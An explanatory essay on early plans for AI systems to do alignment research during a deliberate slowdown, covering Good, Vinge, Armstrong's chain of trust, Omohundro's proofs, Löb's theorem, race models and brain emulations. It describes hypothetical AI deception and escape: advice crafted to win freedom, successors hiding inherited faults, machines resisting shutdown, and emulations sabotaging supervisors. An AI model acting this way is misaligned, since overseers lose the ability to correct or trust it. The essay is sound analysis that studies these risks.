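# Early plans to have AI do alignment research during a slowdown, 1965 to 2022

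## The idea and the terms it needs

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system reliably try to do what its developers or users intend. Between 1965 and 2022, several writers proposed that AI systems should do much of this research themselves, so that moderately capable systems would help people prepare for far more capable ones. Some added that a careful developer should delay building the more capable systems until the work was done. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay, gives the usual motive: making superhuman systems safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, people may need the results very fast, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

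The complete plan makes three claims, and each needs its own defence:

- Machines do the alignment research, or most of it.
- Developers keep those machines at a level of ability where people have good grounds to trust them.
- The time for the work comes from holding back more capable systems.

*Alignment* here concerns what a system tries to do, not how skilled it is. An aligned system can still make mistakes, and a highly capable system can pursue goals that its developers never chose. Alignment also differs from control, because a system can be under control while still planning to escape.

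*Human-level AI* means AI of which a single copy does the work in question about as well as a skilled human researcher. Each copy may run faster than a person, and a developer may run thousands of copies, so human-level AI could produce far more than any human team.

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far above it. The term applies at any speed. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a quick takeoff, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

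A *slowdown* is a deliberate delay in building more capable systems, by one developer or by many. A *lead* is the amount of time by which the leading developer is ahead of the next. A developer that slows down alone can wait only about as long as its lead before another developer overtakes it.

Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals. It employs fifty alignment researchers and has just trained a system that does alignment research about as well as any of them.

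The company could accept only the part of the plan that hands the research to the system. It would run ten thousand copies, keep training a successor at full speed, and move the research to the successor as soon as it was ready, without asking whether anyone had grounds to trust it. Or the company could accept only the limit on ability. It would let nothing stronger than today's system run its servers or advise its managers, because nobody can vouch for anything stronger, but the fifty people would keep the alignment work for themselves and the laboratory would continue training stronger systems. Or it could accept only the delay, stopping training for nine months while the fifty people worked on alignment and the system wrote software for customers.

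All of these policies are coherent, and there is a case for combining them. In nine months, fifty people do 37.5 person-years of research, while ten thousand copies of an AI system working at a human pace do 7,500. Much of that work would be wasted, since research does not divide neatly among ten thousand workers. But if the fifty people are to read the results, each of them faces 150 years' worth of output, and they will end up taking much of it on trust. That is a reason to give the job to a system whose ability is still modest enough for people to test. However, a modest system needs more time than a stronger one would, and rivals are catching up in the meantime.

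The claims are also separate in actual debate. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* offers automated alignment research as a response to the worry that takeoff will leave too little time. It also says that a pause of even a few years at "human-ish-level" would help massively, but that such a pause seems unlikely. Anyone who holds both views has to defend delegating the research to AI without relying on a pause.

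### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. The thought that machines might take over was already in circulation. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. What Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied was a compact argument with a condition attached:

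1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

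The first three steps are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. Good says it follows "unquestionably" but gives little support for it. It requires at least that the difficulty of designing better machines does not grow faster than the designers' ability, and that the machines are willing to keep designing.

Good had considered both in a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He discussed a possible ceiling on machine intelligence and called it "odds on" that there is none. He also granted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, but answered that it could improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He repeated this answer in 1965. It rescues the argument for the explosion, which does not require a docile machine. But Good does not mention that a machine selfish enough to need this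 workaround is a poor candidate for the docile adviser of step 5, on which the happy ending depends.

In his proviso, Good gives the machine the job of working out how people can keep it under control. He requires beforehand only that the machine be docile enough to tell them the answer. In later vocabulary, this is a very pure form of delegated alignment research, in which the only researcher is also the subject of the research. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, takes Good to believe that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn it from the machine. That goes slightly further than Good's sentence, which leaves open that people might find a method first, though he gives them no part in looking for one.

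Good expected people to educate the machine partly by positive and negative reinforcement, as they would a child, but he presented this as a way for it to learn from experience and did not connect it with docility. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) had said that the explosion could end in utopia or in extermination depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". People would presumably have to do this before the explosion. In the 1965 paper, the machine instead tells people how to control it, and the conclusions repeat the claim about the last invention without the proviso about docility.

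Good makes the first of the three claims in the later plans. He makes no claim like the second, because his machine is far beyond people by definition. He thought a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would be uneconomical, and that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. If that is roughly right, human-level systems will not exist for long before stronger ones do, and a plan that relies on a long gap has to create it on purpose. Good did foresee a period in which people and computers would do their best work in close partnership, but he valued its achievements as a way to encourage donors to make large grants for further development.

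On the third claim, Good wanted the reverse. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Barrat observes that people who quote Good nearly always drop this sentence, and often the proviso as well. In Barrat's reading, Good believed that only better thinking could save humanity from the dangers of the time, including war and the nuclear arms race. That reading fits, but it is Barrat's reconstruction. Good himself says that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but admits that the sign of its value "is uncertain", meaning that it might do harm on the same enormous scale.

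If people face grave dangers that a machine could remove, each year of a slowdown means more deaths or more risk, so the slowdown is worthwhile only if it adds enough safety to outweigh that harm. Whether it does depends on how large the other dangers are and how much a year of alignment research can achieve, and Good estimated neither.

He came nearest to the idea of buying time in the 1959 lecture. He expected only a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones, and he wanted to "lengthen the transition period" so that people could adapt. He proposed doing this through more work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers. Presumably this would lengthen the transition by starting it sooner, without delaying its end.

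Good's confidence did not last. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction". He had once urged haste, but he now doubted that anyone could hold back, because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

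### The circularity objection

There is an obvious reply to Good's proviso: advice on control is worth having only from a machine that is already under control.

If an AI that people ask for advice on alignment is not itself aligned, its advice may serve its own ends, and people who follow it may end up worse off than if they had never asked. If the AI is aligned, somebody has already solved the problem for that machine, and its advice comes too late to be needed. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" and accepts that it makes automating alignment research sound unreasonable at first.

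*Godzilla Strategies* makes the complaint with a joke borrowed from the computer scientist James Mickens, who mocked using software to correct hardware errors by comparing it to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla. The essay applies the comparison to using one "maybe-somewhat-aligned AI" to help design another. The joke's serious point is that software depends on the hardware it is supposed to correct, so a fault in one can spoil the other. Two AI systems need not depend on each other so closely, but they might well share the same faults if the same people trained both by the same methods.

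Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, had challenged Good's proviso long before, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quotes it in full and replies that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He then considers a more careful proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about advanced technology, to confine such machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with limited access to data, under masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

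At that ratio, one day for the masters is more than 2,700 years for the prisoner. The example makes a strong case that restricting a machine to advice is no safeguard in itself, because the machine acts on the world through its advice. But the example assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters follow suggestions whose consequences they cannot foresee. Its implications are much less clear for a machine that works at ten times human speed on questions whose answers people can test. Such a machine could still slip in one bad suggestion, and one might be enough, but its masters would have a chance of catching it.

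Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind, but thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine. Competition would then favour the dangerous kind. Even a developer who had found a trustworthy adviser might lose the race to a rival who had not looked for one, which is why the lead and the slowdown matter.

However, more time does not answer the circularity objection. If a company cannot trust its adviser, it has no good reason to rely on the advice it gets during a nine-month pause. The delay helps only if the company can use it to find good reasons to trust the adviser.

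The simple form of the objection is vulnerable because it treats alignment as all or nothing and assumes that the machine giving advice is also the one that needs to be controlled. They are the same machine in Good's sentence, but they don't have to be. Even when they are, "docile enough to tell us" might be a lower bar than "under control", since an employer can get honest work from people he would never want as dictators.

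The later plans suggest ways to find this kind of room. People might extend their trust along a chain of systems, each of which helps them check the next. They might be able to check a piece of research regardless of who produced it, as they check a proof. A machine might become useful for alignment while it is still too weak to do great harm. Jan Leike, the alignment researcher who in 2022 coined the term "alignment MVP" for a system just good enough to speed up the rest of the work, still argues along these lines. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports his hope that building a model as good as people at alignment research, and more trusted than they are to do it well, is a "much easier" challenge than aligning systems smarter than people. Magma, an imaginary AI company in scenarios from 2022, has to try something like this with rivals only months behind.

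*AI for AI safety* states the disagreement most openly, because it includes one side in a definition. It defines the strategies as making central use of future AI labour "without assuming a need for radical, human-labor-driven alignment progress first". The objector thinks people do need that progress first. To show otherwise, a defender has to explain where the first trustworthy adviser comes from and how people would know they had one.

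## Trust passed from one machine to the next

A chain of trust begins with a system that people can check for themselves. That system checks a slightly more capable one, which checks an even more capable one, and so on up to machines that nobody could assess directly. If this works, people need to find only one trustworthy adviser without help. That adviser can be the weakest machine able to start the chain, or even a software copy of a human researcher.

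The argument has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. People can tell whether system 1 is trustworthy.
2. Any trustworthy system can tell whether its successor is trustworthy, and will report truthfully.
3. So if nobody runs a successor until its predecessor has approved it, every system in the chain is trustworthy.

Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. A well-meaning system can still miss a fault in its successor, so "trustworthy" has to include skill at checking. That skill has to increase with each successor, because each is harder to understand than the last. Iterated amplification, a later proposal, tries to provide the added skill by running many copies of the checker. The checker's approval also has to cover how the successor will behave once it is running and judging its own successor, which may differ from how it behaves during the check.

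### Armstrong's chain

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on AI safety at Oxford, proposed such a chain in a 2007 paper. He summarised it and asked for objections in *Chaining God* (Armstrong 2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list. He assumed that self-improving AI is possible and that it will lead to a "GodAI", far beyond human imagination but with a basic grasp of people and their language. He granted that the idea of limited humans guiding such a machine "seems ridiculous".

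Armstrong did not think it any better to give the machine the right goal at the outset. He thought a single wish would not be enough, and neither would coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He suggested instead a long exchange between the GodAI and people. A series of gradually lesser intelligences would stand between them and check at each step that the GodAI is trustworthy.

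In this exchange, the GodAI predicts the likely consequences of a moral system, and people decide whether they find them acceptable. Armstrong's reason is that people are often clueless about a decision's consequences but good at judging them once they see them. If people proposed that the machine maximise self-reported happiness, it might predict a population on permanent medication, and those who had not foreseen this could reject the proposal at once.

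Other cases would be harder, because people would be judging a future world from the GodAI's description of it. Two accurate descriptions of the same future could get opposite verdicts, depending on what each left out. Only the chain could catch a slanted description, so the division of labour cannot replace it. Armstrong called the procedure political because the result depends on which decisions people make along the way and how they make them. He also called it imperfect because he was aiming for a suitably great outcome and did not expect the best one.

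Armstrong claimed in a seminar abstract that his approach reduces the hard problem of friendliness to the "somewhat easier problem of trust". This is plausible for a machine that only gives advice, because it needs only to be honest and submit to checks, whereas making an AI friendly requires people to know what they should want from it. The approach helps less with a machine that will eventually act on its own, because people then also have to trust what it will do.

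*AGI Chaining*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the paper, lists what Armstrong thought should happen when a chain fails. If a system at any level claims to be untrustworthy, or another system claims that it is, people should gather diagnostic information and start from scratch. They should also start over if a system passes its checks and then behaves badly. If the chain refuses to shut down and people can't force it to, they can only try to negotiate. If the chain breaks undetected, they are probably doomed.

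Armstrong's method is slow. Each system may improve only as far as its creator can still understand it, supervision at every level takes time, and each restart goes back to a machine simple enough for people to understand. According to an early version of the wiki summary, the top of the chain also needs consent from the bottom before acting, so a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than people would spend nearly all its time waiting. Armstrong also thought the chain was unlikely to produce a future close to the best possible one, because it would learn only from present human values.

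At some level, a system may report that the chain is slowing it down too much to make further progress. People can then accept that limit or use an untrustworthy machine. Armstrong considered it an advantage that the procedure copes well when the top machine has limited intelligence, and that seems right for a developer without rivals. A developer whose rival is a few months behind would have to make the same choice under pressure, and the rival need not run a chain at all.

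### How reliable is a long chain?

Suppose a chain has ten links, each sound with probability 0.95, and the links fail independently. The whole chain is then sound with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For the whole chain to reach 0.95, each link would need to be sound with probability 0.995.

Shorter steps make each check easier, but they also add links. If halving each step halves the risk at each link, the chain has twenty links, each sound with probability 0.975, and the whole chain is still sound with probability 0.60. If halving each step cuts the risk to a quarter, that probability rises to 0.78. So shorter steps help only if the risk falls faster than the step size, and nobody knows whether it does.

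The links probably would not fail independently. Developers might train all ten systems by the same method, and a flaw in the method could spoil them all. Suppose each link still has a 0.05 chance of a fault, but every fault comes from the shared method. Then either all ten links are sound or none is, and the chain is sound with probability 0.95. If a shared flaw has probability 0.03 and separate faults make up the rest of each link's 0.05, the chain is sound with probability of about 0.79.

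Correlated errors improve the odds because they leave fewer separate ways for the chain to break. But checks are likely to miss shared faults. A system that shares its predecessor's blind spots will approve things it should reject, and so will the next one. People would then have much less reason to believe the figure of 0.95.

Repairs also help. Suppose again that the links are independent, and that people catch four in five of the unsound ones before going on. If they rebuild each faulty link they catch until it passes, the finished chain is sound with a probability of about 0.90. If they instead follow Armstrong's rule and start again from scratch, the probability is about 0.88, because each restart takes them through the early links again, with a new chance of missing a fault. A restart may still be wiser if a visible fault in system 6 suggests a hidden one in system 3.

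A later and more capable system might also find faults that earlier systems missed, though it could correct honest mistakes much more easily than wrong goals. If system 3 is honest but makes mistakes in its proofs, system 6 may well notice and correct them. But if system 3 has passed on aims of its own, system 6 has a reason to hide the fault.

### Omohundro's scaffolding

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wanted a mathematical proof that each system in the sequence was safe. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) begins with a version of the circularity problem: people will probably need powerful autonomous systems to design the safeguards against such systems. He compares the solution to building a stone arch. A half-built arch is unstable, so builders lay the stones on a wooden form and remove it when the arch can stand. In his strategy, a sequence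 of limited and provably safe systems serves as the wooden form. Each system helps to build a more powerful and less limited successor, and to prove that the successor is safe.

Omohundro had already set out the steps in his slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011). System 1 runs on the standard hardware of the time under tight restrictions. People use it to design hardware that is easier to reason about, and then to design system 2, which has fewer restrictions but stronger formal guarantees. System 2 does the same for system 3. Strong guarantees are usually harder to prove for a less restricted system, so the plan relies on better hardware and better methods of proof at every step.

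At the first step, designers would have to prove that the program:

- runs only on specified hardware and uses only specified resources;
- shuts down reliably in specified conditions;
- improves itself only in specified ways;
- starts no computation that breaks these rules.

Omohundro chose these properties to block behaviour he expected from a rational machine. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It resists being switched off because that would stop it playing, and it seeks more resources and more copies of itself so that it can play more. The properties don't mention human values, which makes them comparatively easy to state precisely.

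Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, says that safety is harder to specify for later, more advanced systems that engage directly with the world, and he leaves his approaches to that problem for another time. But people most need the chain of trust for those systems. A proof that a program stays on its own computer does not establish that its advice is honest.

Omohundro insists on proof because he thinks people need to be very certain that an AI is safe. He says an AI that learned human morality by trial and reward might be safe, but it is hard to see how anyone could be convinced enough to deploy it responsibly. A rigorously correct argument for safety, he says, is a mathematical proof, and this is the only path that appears open. That seems too strong. Engineers are rightly confident in bridges based on calculation, testing and long experience, which fall well short of proof.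 But much of that confidence comes from earlier bridges, including some that collapsed, and a chain of AIs provides little experience at each new level of ability.

People can also check a proof without trusting its author, because a small, simple program can go through it line by line. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) asked whether people could use even a hostile AI to obtain a friendly one by accepting only answers they could verify. He later conceded that his scheme did not work.

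However, a proof is always about a model of the machine. A designer might prove that a program never alters memory outside its own area by assuming that reading one memory cell leaves its neighbours unchanged. But in some memory chips, rapid repeated access to one row can flip bits in the next. Omohundro warns in his slides that proofs are "only as good as the accuracy of the model" and that today's hardware is not designed for accurate formal modelling.

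Omohundro also considered developers who would not follow the strategy. In the slides, system 1 designs a "global immune system", and the 2013 essay says that the new infrastructure must detect and stop dangerous systems, preferably before anyone deploys them. He accepted that this suggests a need for pervasive surveillance, which people would have to balance against freedom. He hoped that intelligent systems could limit the surveillance to precisely defined dangers and provably keep everything else private. If the immune system worked, it would give careful developers the time they need, but system 1 would have to design it before less careful developers overtook system 1.

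### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether a machine that acts only on proofs could approve a successor of the same kind. They call such agents "tiling" because the design repeats across generations, like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky wanted to use proofs to avoid a significant independent chance of catastrophe at every self-modification, which fits the calculation about the ten links. Proofs add no such chance at any step if the axioms are true. A false axiom may cause the whole chain to fail, but people take that risk once rather than at each of the ten links.

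A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 creates a problem for the simplest way of formalising such agents. Let T be a consistent formal theory, with axioms and rules of inference, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so for each sentence φ, the language of T has a sentence, written □φ, that means "there is a proof of φ in T".

Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

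T can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself. This is surprising because anyone who relies on T assumes that whatever T proves is true.

The argument uses some standard facts about □. If T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence has a proof. T proves that if an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half. T also proves □φ → □□φ. A construction by Kurt Gödel gives a sentence L equivalent in T to □L → φ, or "if L has a proof, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

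1. By the definition of L, T proves L → (□L → φ).
2. T therefore proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Together with the supposition □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it also proves □L.
7. From □L and □L → φ, T proves φ.

A parent machine that reasons in T might try to build a successor that acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. By reading the successor's program, the parent can establish that any action the successor takes will have such a proof. To conclude that the action will be safe, whatever the successor chooses, the parent needs to prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir. If T's axioms are true,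 T cannot prove this, so the parent cannot approve the successor's actions in general.

The parent could still try to prove for itself that each particular action is safe. But then it would have to anticipate everything the successor might do, so there would be little point in building a more capable one. A version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and computing time, so they face the same difficulty.

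Someone outside the system who believes T's axioms can see that the successor's proofs are as good as the parent's. The parent cannot prove this within T, but that does not imply that the successor is dangerous.

Most of Omohundro's early requirements avoid the obstacle. For example, system 1 could write out a complete proof that a particular program stays within a memory limit. The obstacle does affect the requirement that a program start no computation that breaks the rules. If system 2 may run anything it has proved to be compliant, system 1 has to show that system 2's proofs are reliable, and Löb's theorem obstructs this when both use the same theory. Designers could avoid the problem by having the hardware enforce the rules on every program, whichever system started it. That would work for systems in a container, but the later systems are supposed to leave it.

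### Partial remedies

The parent can reason in a stronger theory than its successor. If people add to T an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, a parent that uses the larger theory can approve a successor that uses plain T. A chain of ten links then needs a stack of theories, each weaker than the one before. The stack eventually runs out, even if it starts at an infinite level. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants only ten links. But the developer has to fix the maximum length at the start, and mathematical strength declines along a chain meant to increase ability.

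Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that more elaborate constructions can avoid the decline. One uses an endless sequence of theories in which each includes an axiom that the next is reliable, subject to a condition. The condition holds for every number, but T can prove only each case separately, not that all the cases hold, which is just enough to block the contradiction. However, the resulting theory proves that a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, is inconsistent, which almost all mathematicians believe to be false.

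Another construction adds an unspecified number k. As long as k is above zero, the parent may accept what its successor proves, with k reduced by one. People can see from outside that k could be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors could be arbitrarily long. It is much less clear what k should mean to the machine that reasons with it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe the underlying puzzles as only partly addressed and leave open how a self-modifying agent should reason with probabilities.

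A commenter on their announcement doubted that the work mattered, since the formal model might be one of ten billion equally likely models of future AI. In the announcement, Yudkowsky had drawn a comparison with chess, writing that someone who cannot say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical chess program. This comparison is a good reason to study the simple case first, but it does not make future machines any more likely to decide what to do by looking for proofs, which today's leading systems do not do.

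Machines that reason with probabilities may be able to avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong, who described the chain, with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance.

Their first result concerns agents that choose a complete policy in advance, covering every situation they might meet. If success depends only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decisions to trust. They also prove a result for agents that decide one action at a time, but only by assuming that the agent never falls into coordination failures with its own later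 decisions. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say that such theorems are a long way from yielding significant practical advice. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, called tiling perhaps the best-motivated theoretical approach to AI safety, but knew of extremely few people who worked on it directly.

### Formal verification in practice

Ordinary formal verification has advanced much further than the theory of self-approving machines. In 2015, Omohundro counted more than a hundred verification systems, which engineers had used on hardware, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating systems. Intel began to verify its hardware after a division error in the Pentium chip cost it $475 million. Omohundro still called the world's computing infrastructure "woefully buggy" and expected intelligent systems to help repair it once people had a basis for trusting them.

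Some of that help has arrived, because AI systems in 2026 can write long proofs, mostly in mathematics, that a simple program checks. This makes one laborious part of Omohundro's plan easier, but somebody still has to state what the proof should establish. Developers can do this for the software that confines an AI system, where the requirements resemble his early ones. But the leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a formal definition of "tries to do what its users intend" that a proof about those numbers could use.

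## A lead as time for safety research

A developer that stops to check each system before building the next gives its rivals time to catch up. How long it can spend on checks without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead and on how much risk its rivals would take to pass it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this as an idealised race. Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed the chain of AIs, and Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who was then at Oxford. Carl Shulman worked on the model while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI.

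### What a leader can afford

The teams in the model compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e = 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

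Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s. The follower can stay behind or cut its own safety enough to overtake.

1. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Its expected utility is s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Its own AI then succeeds with about that probability, so its expected utility is about s − Δ.
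3. Overtaking therefore pays if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.
4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the race ends in disaster with probability 0.6. The follower gets a payoff of 0.2 whether it stays behind or overtakes, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

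In this model, one unit of capability is the gain a team gets from dropping all its precautions. The model doesn't include time, but if complete safety would delay a team by a year, a lead of 0.5 corresponds to about six months. At full enmity, a leader with that lead can take half the precautions without losing the race, which uses up its whole lead. At enmity of 0.5, it can take all of them, because the follower would rather see a safe rival win than win at even odds of disaster. So a leader can sometimes delay for longer than its lead if its rivals aren't too strongly opposed to its winning.

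Reducing the extra work that safety requires would help as much as a longer lead. Iterated amplification is meant to reduce that work so much that a careful developer needs no delay.

### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill largely decides the race and recklessness adds little. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions at all. For μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

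| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the danger rises because the top two are likely to be closer together. With μ = 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

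More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge also adds danger. The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because each must then choose one level of safety for both close and easy races. If the teams know where they stand, the leader of a close race gives up nearly all its precautions. The safety gained when a leader is far ahead doesn't make up for this, because a leader can't be more than completely safe.

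This result complicates any plan to use a lead for safety research, because the developer has to know that it is ahead. But it is an average over many possible races. A developer that is far ahead does better if it knows this, because it can then take full precautions without losing the race.

The model also assumes that teams can choose to be safer and know how much they give up by doing so. A commenter on *AI Arms Race* objected that teams may need some safety to be effective in the real world. That seems right for faults that show up early, such as a system that ignores instructions, and it would limit how far racing teams cut safety. It would not help with a fault that shows up only after the system has won. The model leaves out what a team does with the time it gains and how much research it can do in a month.

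### Four years into four thousand

Faster researchers get more done within the same lead. Anna Salamon drew a striking conclusion from this in a talk on joint work with Shulman. MIRI (2014), which employed both at the time, dates the talk to AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the broad abilities of a person.

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* is about software that copies a particular person's brain so exactly that it behaves as that person would. She starts from a race in which one side is some months or years ahead. Her example is the nuclear bomb, for which she gives the United States a lead of four years. If the leading side gets emulations first, and has the hardware to run them a thousand times faster than people, its four-year lead becomes four thousand years to design safety measures.

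Salamon claimed that emulations would probably be a better starting point than ordinary researchers. They are a relatively known quantity with human values, and a developer could test one repeatedly from the same saved state before giving it a narrow role. But she did not think that emulations would make the world safe by themselves. If people can design AGI, emulated people can design it sooner, so the period of emulations has to end in AGI or in a lasting halt to research.

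In the conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that developers could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to copy and to design institutions for the copies. Salamon also mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority thought emulation would be the safer route. The participants were attending an event on the singularity, the upheaval expected when machines surpass people, so the poll is weak evidence of what other people thought.

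The figure of four thousand years assumes that all of the work speeds up. Suppose that a fraction f of it still runs at human speed, while the rest runs k times faster. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k),

which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work stays slow and k is 1,000, the speed-up is 9.9, and four years become about forty. Faster emulations hardly matter at that point, since even k = 100 gives 37 years. If one part in a hundred stays slow, the four years become about 364. One part in a thousand is enough to halve the original four thousand.

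Doing forty years of research in four years would still be ten times the normal pace. At that pace, Magma's lead of six months to two years in the 2022 scenarios would allow five to twenty years of work.

Computing is one of the things that would stay slow, so computers would seem slower to fast emulations. Salamon counted this as an advantage. She cited Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every eighteen months. For researchers who run a thousand times faster, those eighteen months last 1,500 years, which gives them far longer to keep track of the AI programs they are testing.

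But the same slowness delays their experiments. These researchers would wait 83 years of their own time for a program that takes a month to run. Salamon's abstract suggests that they would therefore rely more on deep theoretical understanding and less on computing power. That would be welcome if such a theory can be found. Much of today's alignment research consists of training and testing large neural networks, and nobody knows how much of that work theory could replace.

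A lead can also be lost to theft. Spies in the American project helped the Soviet Union build the atomic bomb it first tested in 1949. The Soviet Union still had to build factories after stealing the design, but a thief with enough hardware could run a stolen emulation at once. The leader would have to keep the emulation file secret for four years to get its forty years of work.

### Waiting for emulations that people can trust

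The calculation so far starts when the leader has emulations it can trust. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, pointed out that useful but untrustworthy emulations may come first. Early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, to work better. They could be productive without being stable, loyal or humane.

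A business or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing an enormous competitive advantage. The longer it waited, the more likely someone else would be to widely deploy untrustworthy emulations, in which case the cautious developer would have given up its lead without keeping dangerous systems out of use.

Shulman asked whether the crude emulations could help produce trustworthy ones sooner. Suppose a company has a two-year lead, and its staff would need three years to produce trustworthy emulations on their own. They would lose the lead with a year of work left. If crude emulations made the research three times as fast, the staff would finish in one year, with a year of lead left. A speed-up of 1.5 would let them finish just as the lead ran out. People would have to supervise the crude emulations to prevent escape or sabotage, which would slow the work, but Shulman argued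 that large speed-ups were still possible.

This makes the plan much less dependent on a long lead, but it brings back the circularity objection. The company would be using AI systems it doesn't trust to build the ones it intends to trust, and a fault in the crude systems could carry over to their successors.

Even faithful copies of a person might become less predictable in large numbers, so knowing how that person behaves is a limited guide to how thousands of copies would behave. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but they could also be more likely to override human values.

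### Brain-like AI might come first

A developer who accepts all this still has to get emulations before other kinds of advanced AI, and Salamon said she was most uncertain about this part. Emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to turn the images into a working model. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra money might do the most good there. But progress in any of these areas also helps people build AI that borrows the brain's methods without copying anyone's values.

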